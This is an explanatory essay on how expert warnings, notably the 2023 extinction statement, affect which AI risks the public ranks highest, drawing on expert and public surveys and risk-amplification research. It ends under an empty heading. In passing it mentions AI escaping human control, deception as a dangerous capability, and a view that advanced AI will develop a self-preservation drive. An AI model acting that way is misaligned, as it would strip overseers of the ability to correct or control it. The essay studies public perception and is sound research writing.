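# How Expert Warnings Shape Which AI Risks the Public Puts First

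## What the question is and the terms needed to follow it

People who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) often warn the public about it. Some warn of lost jobs, biased decisions or false information. Others warn that AI could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. Political scientists and psychologists study whether people believe these warnings, and whether those who believe a warning then put that danger ahead of other AI risks. The answer matters to governments because they take advice from experts but need the public's consent.

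### The warning of May 2023 and its critics

One of the best-known warnings is the *Statement on AI Risk*, published on May 30, 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research and advocacy group. Signers of the one-sentence statement hold that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by the day of release, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three leading AI developers.

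The sentence gives no argument, no account of how extinction might happen, no probability and no date, so readers have little to go on except the claim and the names under it. In a short preamble, the Center for AI Safety wrote that people can find it difficult to voice worry about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to make widely known how many experts and public figures took those risks seriously. In the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), its director, Dan Hendrycks, named malicious use and misinformation as immediate risks and asked governments to confront the threat to human existence as well.

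Critics answered the same day. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) granted that recent advances might have made such a disaster more likely, but they doubted that preventing it was a global priority. They argued that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and they supposed that most signers thought runaway AI was some way off. Existing systems were already doing harm that people could act on now. Lazar and colleagues also expected a "rogue human" with AI's help to become dangerous much earlier than a rogue AI. They distrusted the company heads who had signed, because those executives stood to gain power from the regulations they proposed.

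The journal *Nature* took a similar line in an editorial that June. In an excerpt on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, the editors complained that doomsday talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. They concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" do not help. Price and Connelly (2023) quote this passage in their reply, *Nature and the Machines*. Alex Hanna, who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily Bender were blunter in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argued that AI's power to wipe out humanity is imaginary and that the real threat is harms such as wrongful arrests, spreading surveillance, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing and health care.

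Several of the critics predicted that talk of extinction draws people's attention away from present harms. Surveys can test this prediction, called the *distraction hypothesis*, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) did so in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The critics were also ranking dangers, but no survey can settle which danger deserves the top place.

### Two groups of risk that overlap

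The debate divides AI risks into two groups. A *near-term harm*, sometimes called an *immediate risk*, is one that AI already causes or that people expect it to cause soon, such as job loss, bias, misinformation or harm to children. A *catastrophic risk* is a possible harm on the scale of mass death, loss of human control or extinction. Extinction and permanent loss of control are also called *existential risks*.

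Members of the public seem to distinguish existential risks from immediate ones. Hoes and Gilardi ran a factor analysis, a way of checking which answers rise and fall together, and found that people's ratings of the two kinds of risk formed separate clusters.

The dangers themselves are harder to separate. Brauner and Chan, who had volunteered to help draft the statement and collect signatures, argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (2023) that both groups of risk grow from the same causes: engineers do not know how to make AI systems reliably do what they intend, and companies compete to release those systems with little accountability. One of their examples is a health system's algorithm that discriminated against Black patients because it used past spending as its measure of medical need, and past spending on them had been lower. Brauner and Chan worry about extinction for a similar reason,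 since a much more capable system with the wrong goal could do irreversible damage.

Experts also think some familiar, near-term harms could cause a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks with 272 experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasoning and may revise their answers. On average, the panel gave false information a 12.8% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments take no new precautions. For inequality and unemployment, the figure was 11% even with cost-effective precautions in place. The threshold for a catastrophe was fairly low, however, since financial losses of more than $100 billion would meet it, as would more than a million deaths. The panel thought that job loss could do damage on a huge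 scale, but this does not mean they thought it could cause human extinction.

### Who passes for an expert

The Center for AI Safety's website lists the signers under two labels. "AI Scientists" includes professors such as Hinton, but also Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is listed under "Other Notable Figures" with Bill Gates and a US congressman. Hendrycks, who headed the organisation campaigning for the statement, is listed as a scientist. A newspaper reader would have had trouble telling whether the warning came from science, business or a campaign. Roose's headline described the signers as industry leaders, but Brauner and Chan objected that most were academics who did not work for industry.

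Ethicists and social scientists also have a claim to be called experts. They have spent years documenting what AI does to job applicants, welfare claimants and suspects, and Lazar and colleagues complained that many of them had raised large-scale risks but received less attention. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told *Nature* that letters from industry leaders were "essentially drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

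The word "expert" covers academic researchers, company scientists and chief executives, ethicists, and campaigners with technical knowledge, and one person can be several of these at once. Experts often disagree. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or publications in machine learning and found that their beliefs tended to cluster around two views, either that AI is a tool people can control and switch off or that advanced AI is an agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Asked how far they agreed, from 1 to 5, that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Even so, more than three in four of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks. The gap between the groups is probably real, but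 its size is uncertain because only a tenth of those invited replied and only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

The much larger panel of Saeri and colleagues was no more united. Each expert chose the three risks that worried them most. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8% of the experts picked. If the choices had been spread evenly across all 24 risks, 12.5% of the experts would have picked each one. The experts therefore leaned towards some risks, but no risk came close to a majority, so the public has no agreed expert ranking to adopt.

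### Words for the warning and for the response

An *expert signal* is a public statement about how serious a risk is, made by someone presented as knowledgeable about AI. The 2023 statement is one example. The definition depends on how the speaker is presented because most readers cannot check anyone's credentials.

An *elite cue* is the known position of a prominent person or group, which people use as a shortcut when forming an opinion. Someone who has never thought about whether AI could cause human extinction may decide the worry is reasonable after learning that Bill Gates shares it. A *party cue* is an elite cue that comes from a political party or its leaders. For example, a voter may turn against a rule for AI companies because the other party's leader proposed it. The same text can be both a signal and a cue. The 2023 statement is a signal to readers who take in its claim, but it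 acts as a cue for those who look only at the signatures.

A *frame* is a presentation that stresses some aspects of an issue over others. For example, a newspaper can describe a new AI system as a step towards machines that threaten human survival or as a threat to office jobs. In remarks that Vice reported in 2023, the AI researcher Deborah Raji objected to a frame when she asked why a problem had to count as existential before anyone thought it mattered.

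Three more terms describe the audience's response. *Concern* is how worried a person says they are about one risk, rated by itself. For example, a parent may tell a pollster that they are "very worried" about AI-written false news. *Priority* is where a person places a risk when they must rank it against other risks or issues. The same parent may put job loss first and false news third. *Salience* is how readily an issue comes to mind as important without prompting, as when a voter asked to name the country's biggest problem says "AI" before anyone has mentioned it.

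People can easily confuse concern with priority. A respondent may be very worried about all 24 of the risks in the Delphi study but can put only one of them first. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in July 2023 the polling firm YouGov put the statement's exact wording to 1,001 US voters for the AI Policy Institute, and 70% agreed with it. Those voters agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority but did not rank it against anything, so the poll did not measure priority in the sense used here.

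Even experts can rank risks differently depending on how they are asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth among the Delphi panel's top concerns but twentieth when experts rated the severity of each risk. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may come to mind easily, or that experts weigh things the severity scale leaves out. The gap may also come partly from who answered, since experts rated severity only for risks they knew well but chose their top concerns from the full list. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) caution in *What Does the Public Think About AI?* that the results of public surveys also depend heavily on wording, sampling and timing, and that what people think about AI does not translate directly into how they act.

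### How a survey experiment works

An ordinary poll cannot show whether a warning changed anyone's mind, because people who read warnings may already have been worried. In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly divide respondents into groups, show the groups different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Hoes and Gilardi, for example, showed separate groups five news items about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and showed a control group nothing. Because assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in age, politics, earlier worry and every other trait, measured or not. Any difference in their answers therefore comes from the texts plus random noise, as EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains.

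The *effect size* is how big that difference is. Suppose 1,000 people read a warning and rate their concern at 3.2 out of 5 on average, while 1,000 who read nothing average 3.0. The effect is 0.2 points, roughly what would happen if one reader in five moved up one point and the rest didn't change. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers spread. If the standard deviation is 1.2, the effect here is 0.17 standard deviations. The *confidence interval* shows how uncertain the estimate is because of chance. In this example the 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.3. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. With only 100 people in each group, the interval would run from about −0.13 to 0.53. Because that range includes zero,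 the researchers could not rule out that the warning did nothing.

A small or missing effect may also be due to *pretreatment*. Diaz, Grady and Kuklinski (2020) use this term in *Survey Experiments and the Quest for Valid Interpretation* for cases where some respondents have encountered the message before the experiment begins. Newspapers around the world covered the extinction warning in 2023, so an experiment that shows it to people a year later may measure only the effect of one more reminder.

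### What the public might do with a warning

Warnings have continued, most recently from company heads in September 2026. Three rival accounts describe how the public responds to them.

On one account, the public follows expert signals. People know little about AI, so they defer to those who know more, and after a warning about extinction they worry more about it and rank it higher among AI risks. The distraction hypothesis is a version of this account in which present harms get less attention as a result. Alternatively, the public may resist. People may distrust the messenger, as many of the 2023 critics did, or find the danger too remote, so their views stay the same or move away from the expert's. Finally, people may accept the warning but keep their own ranking. They come to believe that AI could be catastrophic, and say so when asked, but still put jobs or false information first.

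A study that measures only concern cannot distinguish following from accepting, because concern about extinction rises in both cases. Only a question that makes people choose between risks can separate them. Resistance is also hard to identify, because a group whose views do not change after reading a warning may have rejected it or may have heard and absorbed it earlier. Researchers cannot tell which unless they know what people had already heard. Different accounts can also hold for different people at once, since a warning that persuades one party's voters may harden the other party's voters against it.

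## Where experts and the public differ on AI risks

An expert warning can change how the public ranks AI risks only if the public and experts already rank them differently. Most surveys that compare the two groups find the public more worried, but the public could worry more and still fear the same things most. A *level gap* is a difference in how worried two groups are about a risk, while a *rank gap* is a difference in where they rank it among their worries. If the public became twice as worried about every AI risk, the level gaps would widen but the rank gaps would not change.

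### Seven worries compared

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the two groups using surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. In August 2024, the Center surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel recruited through random samples of home addresses, and weighted their answers to match the adult population. Between August and October, it also surveyed 1,013 experts, who had to live in the United States, do work or research related to AI, and have presented or published at one of 21 AI conferences in 2023 or 2024. These conferences included NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, a conference on algorithmic fairness, and business events such as the AI in Finance Summit. About 12% of the people on the researchers' list replied. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole population of AI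 experts, so the team could not weight these answers, which represent only the experts who responded.

Both groups rated their concern about seven possible effects of AI. The table shows the share of each group that was "extremely" or "very" concerned about each effect, and how the effect ranked within that group. A few shares may be off by a percentage point because they are sums of rounded figures.

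| Worry | Public | Place | Experts | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI used to impersonate people | 78% | 1 | 65% | 2 |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 2 | 59% | 3 |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 3 | 70% | 1 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 4 | 52% | 5 |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 5 | 37% | 6 |
| Job loss | 56% | 6 | 25% | 7 |
| Bias in AI decisions | 55% | 7 | 55% | 4 |

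Job loss shows the widest gap in how worried the two groups were, with the public 31 points above the experts. Yet it ranked only sixth of seven risks for the public and seventh for the experts. Americans worried more about impersonation, misused data and false information. The two groups were equally worried about bias, but it ranked last for the public and fourth for the experts.

However, the difference in how experts and the public rank bias is not robust. The public's four lowest worries are within three points of one another, and the margin of sampling error is plus or minus 1.6 points, so their order could easily be due to chance. Counting only people who were "extremely" concerned also removes the difference, since bias then ranks fifth among experts and ties for fifth among the public.

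Rankings also omit how far apart the worries are. On average across the seven worries, 63% of the public and 52% of the experts were highly concerned, an 11-point gap. Concern about job loss was 7 points below the public's average but 27 points below the experts'. So the public gives jobs more relative weight than the experts do, though the rankings hardly show it. After allowing for the 11-point gap, experts worry more than the public about inaccurate information.

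Experts and the public disagree partly about what will happen to jobs. Over the next 20 years, 64% of the public but only 39% of the experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. However, the experts were more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers, with 62% expecting fewer jobs compared with 33% of the public, and 73% of each group expected fewer jobs for cashiers. The two groups may also have had different things at stake, since 76% of the experts expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public.

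The survey asked how concerned people were about each risk, not which risks they would put first, so the ranking in the table is inferred from their answers. The list also didn't include extinction or loss of control. The nearest question was how likely AI was to "cause major harm to humans" within 20 years, and 35% of the public and 20% of the experts thought this extremely or very likely. Major harm could mean anything from fatal car crashes to the end of humanity. The question also measured expectation, and a person may worry a great deal about something unlikely. The survey therefore cannot show whether either group would have placed extinction above false information, or whether a small number of experts would have rated it above everything else. It does show that inaccurate information was the experts' most widespread worry among the seven risks listed, a qualification that newspapers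 can easily drop.

### Where extinction comes when the list includes it

A year earlier, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues had asked both groups about extinction for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). In October 2023 they surveyed 400 registered US voters and 120 researchers who had published at the three leading machine-learning conferences. The 18 scenarios in the survey included biased hiring, lost privacy, terrorist attacks with biological weapons, the collapse of civilisation and human extinction. Participants used one slider to rate how likely each scenario was within a decade or two, and another, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", to rate how much it would affect society.

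Voters rated AI risks as both more likely and more damaging than experts did, and the gap was about twice as large for impact as for likelihood. The pattern of the ratings was much the same in both groups. Both thought existential scenarios were much less likely than economic or ethical ones, such as lost jobs or lost privacy, but much more damaging if they happened. One clear exception was misuse, such as terrorist attacks with AI weapons, which voters rated as more likely and more damaging, relative to other risks, than experts did. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were alarmist or the experts complacent.

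The survey used separate sliders for likelihood and impact, and extinction's rank depends on the measure. For both groups, it ranks near the bottom by likelihood and near the top by impact. The survey is now a historical baseline, and its expert data are limited because only 120 of the 8,000 researchers the team emailed responded.

More recent figures exist only for the public. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a survey of 403 people in the United States that the website Clearer Thinking ran in October 2025. Participants rated their concern about 16 issues from 0 to 4. Misinformation ranked first, scams and manipulation second, AI in the hands of authoritarian governments third, and job loss fourth. Superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities and might harm humanity, ranked thirteenth. The possibility that AI systems suffer ranked last and was the only issue with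 an average rating below 2 ("somewhat concerned").

Many adjacent risks in this list have overlapping confidence intervals, so the risk in thirteenth place could as well be eleventh or fourteenth. The top three are clearly separated from the bottom twelve, and this sample clearly worried less about superintelligence than about misinformation. Catastrophic risks are spread across the ranking, however, since autonomous weapons, in sixth place, and handing ever more control to AI, in seventh, could also end in catastrophe. The participants came from an online recruitment platform, and only ten called themselves experts, so the study cannot measure a gap between experts and the public.

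People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others, and a single factor, their general level of worry about AI, accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers. The other half could partly reflect the separate clusters of existential and immediate risk that Hoes and Gilardi found. The researchers also gave a random half of the participants a longer description of each issue, with examples. For superintelligence, the description mentioned the possible end of all life on earth. The longer descriptions raised average concern by only 0.14 points on the 0–4 scale, which could be chance. This tested the effect of detail rather than expert authority, since participants were not told what experts thought.

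The closest expert counterpart is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of people who had posted AI papers online since 2020. It received 4,260 usable replies in June and July 2024, about three-quarters of them from people in universities or research organisations. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. Because each person was asked for one thing, the answers come closer to showing priorities than the ratings do. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), careless or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%), while 3.4% named existential risk.

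The last figure somewhat understates worry about catastrophe because the team put answers about alignment and control (4.0%), very advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) in separate categories. Even with these three added, the total is at most about 10% of the researchers, since one answer could fall into as many as three categories.

O'Donovan and colleagues also gave the researchers a list of harms from a 2023 official survey of the British public. Both groups chose the same top three: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. The public ranked worse customer service fourth, while the researchers ranked less social contact fourth. Among the public, 28% thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 9% of the researchers. The comparison is rough because the public sample was British and the researcher sample was worldwide, but the researchers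 based in Britain answered much like the others. As in the 2023 comparison of voters and machine-learning authors, the two groups differed more in their level of concern than in how they ranked the risks.

Job loss was the fourth most common chief worry among the paper authors, yet the conference experts were less concerned about it than about any of the other six effects. Both results can be right, because a worry that a few people hold strongly will show up in answers to an open question, while the many who hold it weakly lower its average rating. About 7% of the paper authors named job loss as their greatest worry, and only 7% of the conference experts were "extremely" concerned about it.

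### How each group weighs risk against benefit

If experts and the public fear similar things, they may differ in how worried they are because they see different benefits to weigh against the risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe et al., 2024) reports a survey of 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. (Philipp Brauner, a communication scientist at RWTH Aachen University, is not the Brauner who helped with the 2023 statement.) The team wrote 71 short scenarios, ranging from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each participant rated a random 15 of them for how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad overall.

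The experts thought the scenarios more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did, and felt more positive about them. They also combined risk and benefit differently. A simple way to write the idea is

V = a + b·B − c·R

where V is a person's overall judgment of a scenario, B its perceived benefit, R its perceived risk, and a, b and c are numbers that the researcher estimates from the answers. The weight b shows how much benefits count and c how much risks count. Among the experts, risk counted for less relative to benefit.

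Suppose, with invented numbers, that a member of the public and an expert each rate a scenario 4 for benefit and 4 for risk, and that a is zero. If the member of the public gives both a weight of 0.5, the overall judgment is 0, which is neutral. If the expert gives benefit a weight of 0.6 and risk 0.3, it is 1.2, which is favourable. They reach different judgments despite giving the same ratings, so persuading the public to accept the experts' estimates would close only part of the gap. The weights also suggest that a warning that raised perceived risk equally in both groups would shift the public's overall judgment more, relative to the effect of benefits, though Brauner and colleagues did not test warnings.

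The size of the gap depended on the subject. The two groups judged AI in medical diagnosis and criminal use of AI similarly, but they differed over letting AI decide legal cases or make political decisions. The study included only 119 experts, all academics, so it is weak evidence of what engineers in companies think.

A survey by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), which O'Donovan and colleagues summarise, fits this account. The researchers grouped 2,352 AI scientists and a public sample by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. About 41% of the scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. Many experts who sound relaxed about AI may therefore see its dangers clearly and think they are worth accepting.

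Outside AI, experts are sometimes as worried as the public, or more so. Brauner and colleagues note that health experts tend to see more danger in smoking and obesity than the public does, and that the two groups often agree about hurricanes in hurricane-prone areas. Knowledge and expertise alone therefore do not determine which group will see more danger.

### How far experts disagree about catastrophe

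Experts' estimates of catastrophic risk differ by a factor of ten or more, so a single figure for "the experts" hides more disagreement on this topic than on other AI risks. The best-known figure comes from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. One question asked for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is three times the median, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

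Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take the AI Impacts survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said he declined because many of the questions took the viewpoint of people who already believed in existential risk. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers replied that they had asked about such outcomes in four wordings, and that the median was 5% in three of them and 10% in the other. This shows that the answer is stable across those wordings, but it does not fully meet the objection, since a question that names extinction may lead people to treat it as a real possibility however the rest is phrased. O'Donovan and colleagues avoided this prompt by asking an open question, but that measures what comes to mind first, and a researcher who gives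 extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about disinformation.

Newer surveys give a wider range, mostly because they cover different outcomes. In late 2025 the Delphi panel of Saeri and colleagues rated "dangerous capabilities" as the most likely source of catastrophe by 2030. These are AI abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or AI pursuing the wrong goals. The panel's average estimate of the probability was 21.5% (confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) if organisations and governments took no new precautions. In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked its panel of AI experts about several outcomes. Some of the questions in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* depend on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. "Slow" progress means that AI remains a capable assistant,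 and "rapid" progress means that it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Survey | Outcome | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similar permanent disempowerment | No date | 5% (median) |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Dangerous capabilities cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
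| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | One AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion | 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of humanity, slow progress | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | The same, rapid progress | 2100 | 10% (median) |

The 5% and 62% estimates, made three years apart, refer to different events, so they do not show that expert fear rose that much. The 62% refers to an event that could be a single cyberattack, and the experts most often expected such harm from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks. For the largest catastrophes, the 2026 estimates are above or below the earlier 5%, depending on how fast AI progresses. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress was rapid, and about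 30% if it was slow.

Some researchers at the leading companies give much higher estimates than these medians. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50% without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. These are sincere expert estimates, but they come from people who chose to state them publicly, so they don't show what a typical researcher thinks.

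Researchers' expectations about where AI is heading explain some of the differences in their concerns. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 51% of researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI as capable as people at every kind of task, is inevitable. Of the researchers who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a main worry, compared with 1% of those who did not. Familiarity may also matter. Field found that many people highly skilled in machine learning had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. The less worried may not have met the arguments, or people who already worry may be the ones who seek them out.

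### How the choice of experts changes the gap

The Forecasting Research Institute put its question about a major AI-driven harm to the general public too, and there the usual gap turned round. The public's estimate was 35%, against 62% for the AI experts and 70% for superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events. In the conference sample of McClain and colleagues, by contrast, it was the public that more often expected major harm, by 35% to 20%. (The two 35% figures are different things: one is a typical probability, the other a share of people.)

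One possible reason for the reversal is that the surveys asked different kinds of experts. Authors and speakers at AI conferences mostly build or apply AI, while members of a forecasting panel repeatedly estimate the chances of specified events and explain their reasoning. The surveys were also two years apart, and AI improved quickly in that time. The questions differed too, since "major harm to humans" is vague, while $100 billion in damage is a specific threshold that an expert on cyberattacks may think is easy to reach. Separating these causes would require asking several kinds of experts the same question at the same time.

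The measured gap between experts and the public depends partly on who is in the expert sample. McClain and colleagues found that 56% of their experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public, a gap of 39 points. The share was 63% among male experts and 36% among female experts, which implies that about three-quarters of the sample were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the expert figure would have been about 50% and the gap 33 points. Which gap is the right one depends on whether "the experts" means the field as it is or a panel balanced by design. Experts' views also differed by employer, with 60% of those at universities having little or no confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private companies.

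Self-selection among respondents is harder to correct for. The response rate was 12% for the conference experts, 7.6% for the paper authors and 1.5% for the 2023 machine-learning authors. People alarmed about AI may be keener to answer a survey on its risks, while others decline because they distrust the questions, as Dietterich did. Before a Harvard event on existential risk, the audience answered a question adapted from the 2023 researcher survey. Their median answer was in the 40–60% range, roughly ten times the researchers' figure. They were not a sample of experts, and the wording differed slightly, but a survey invitation that appealed mainly to experts with similar views would produce a very worried sample.

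The panel that Saeri and colleagues assembled raises a similar difficulty by design. It included risk managers from financial firms and other large companies, staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, academics and government policymakers, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. These people know more about AI risk than the average author of a machine-learning paper, and many of them chose to work on it because they thought it serious. They are therefore the better experts on risk, but the paper authors are a better sample of what people who make AI typically believe. Any poll that reports a gap between "experts" and the public reflects a choice between these two groups.

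## How an expert warning reaches the public

Most people who heard of the 2023 extinction statement learned of it from a newspaper, a broadcaster, a social media post or a friend, not from the Center for AI Safety's website. Any of these sources may have made the message starker or added a doubt. A warning's effect depends partly on such changes.

The *social amplification of risk* framework, set out in *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), is a widely used description of how warnings reach the public. It was meant to explain why some hazards that specialists consider minor cause great alarm, while the public takes little notice of some serious ones. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States was unlikely to kill anyone through radiation, yet it led to stricter rules, more opposition to nuclear power and less use of reactors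 worldwide. People showed little interest in radon gas in their homes, although its dangers were well documented. *Amplification* is the growth of public concern in cases like Three Mile Island, and *attenuation* is its weakening in cases like radon.

### How a signal grows or fades

The process starts with an event, such as an accident, or with a report about a risk. Kasperson and colleagues call the resulting information a *signal*. Their term is broader than "expert signal" because it also covers news of an explosion.

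Information about a risk reaches the public through two main channels, the news media and informal networks of friends, neighbours and co-workers. On the way it passes through *amplification stations*, the people and institutions that receive the information and pass on their own version of it. These include journalists, government agencies, campaign groups, opinion leaders and the scientists who first assess the risk. In 1984, for example, when the public was worried about food and groundwater, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed the crop fumigant ethylene dibromide. The agency concentrated on exposure through food and groundwater, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed many people to the chemical. The press and the public therefore heard about cancer risks from food and water but not from the air.

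Several features of the information about a hazard can increase public concern. Repeated stories can raise fear regardless of their content, and open dispute among experts makes people doubt that anyone understands the hazard. Dramatic reports make a danger easier to remember, such as those from Three Mile Island warning that a hydrogen bubble could blow the head off the reactor. Symbolic associations also matter, so a message from a group of Nobel laureates may attract more attention and belief than an industry press release.

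Audiences then judge what the news implies. A train wreck that kills many people may cause little lasting alarm because people think they understand trains, but a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can look like a sign of worse to come. Kasperson and colleagues call this the event's *signal value*. An official's resignation for reasons of conscience can also have high signal value, because it suggests that managers are hiding a danger.

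Finally, people's reactions have secondary effects, such as lost sales, new regulation or distrust of similar technologies, and news of these effects can start the process again. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers at first welcomed their rivals' trouble, but worldwide consumption of the cheese then fell by more than 25%, whoever made it.

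The extinction statement fits this account fairly well. No accident had prompted it, so much of its force came from symbols, chiefly the names of the Turing Award winners and company heads who signed it. Critics disputed it the same day. Kasperson and colleagues expect dispute to increase concern when people already fear a risk, so the critics may have helped spread a worry they thought misplaced.

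The framework is better as a description than as an explanation. Its creators called it "fledgling" and left open whether a full theory could ever predict public reactions. Almost any outcome fits it afterwards, because an analyst can call a warning "amplified" if it catches on and "attenuated" if it fails. One link in the chain has some experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic from person to person, and the retelling amplified the risk.

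### Extinction on Twitter

Neri and Cozman (2020), in *The role of experts in the public perception of risk*, applied the framework to AI with Twitter data from 2007 to 2018. They looked for when a significant link between AI and risk appeared. People mostly linked AI with the risk of extinction, and this link became popular after the fourth quarter of 2014. That December, the BBC reported the physicist Stephen Hawking's warning that AI could end mankind. Neri and Cozman concluded that experts' public statements, not actual disasters, had so far driven the perception of AI risk.

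Newspapers offer some independent support. Fast and Horvitz studied 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times* and found growing concern about losing control of AI, alongside hopes for health care (summarised in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026).

Tweets can show when discussion of a subject changed and which dangers people mentioned, but not how many people in the wider population were worried. Twitter's users were not a cross-section of the public, and the most active accounts post far more than the rest. A person who shared Hawking's warning may have believed it, mocked it or found it interesting. The conclusion about experts rests on what people posted and when. To show how the idea spread from one account to another, researchers would have to reconstruct the network, which Neri and Cozman left to later work.

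Surveys can capture worries that rarely appear in popular posts. *Balancing risks and benefits* (Kouloukoui, de Marcellis-Warin and Warin, 2025) compares surveys of about 1,000 people each in 2018 and 2021 with some 7.5 million tweets. It reports constant concern about risks such as the dehumanisation of services, at 86%. Few people would tweet about a helpline with no human staff the way they might about human extinction. Neri and Cozman's finding therefore describes the public conversation about AI risk better than it describes how the public ranks those risks.

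### What the news gives people to think about

In 1972, the communication scholars Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw introduced the term *agenda-setting* for the effect of news coverage on which issues people think about, as distinct from what they think about them. An article that ridicules the extinction warning may persuade its readers that the danger is imaginary and still make extinction more salient to them. People have to encounter a message before it can persuade them, as in the political scientist John Zaller's model of how people form opinions.

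Agenda-setting can affect which risks people put first because their attention is limited. Kasperson and colleagues noted that repeated stories draw attention towards one risk and away from others. They also cited evidence that people's estimates of the main causes of death are related to how much coverage each cause gets. This does not prove that the coverage came first, since editors also print what they think readers already care about.

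Agenda-setting can distort the public's view of AI because the news doesn't choose its stories at random. The media give disproportionate space to rare or dramatic risks, according to Kasperson and colleagues. A research review in *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (Lüders, Promies and colleagues, 2026) found that journalists choose experts for their prominence, attractiveness and concise speech, and for their willingness to support the journalist's own argument. The 25 scholars whom Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that AI stories swing between threat and miracle cure. Chubb and colleagues concluded that stories about everyday uses get less coverage because they bring in less attention and advertising revenue. However, the interviews recorded the scholars' impressions of the media in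 2020, before ChatGPT was released.

### Whom journalists quote

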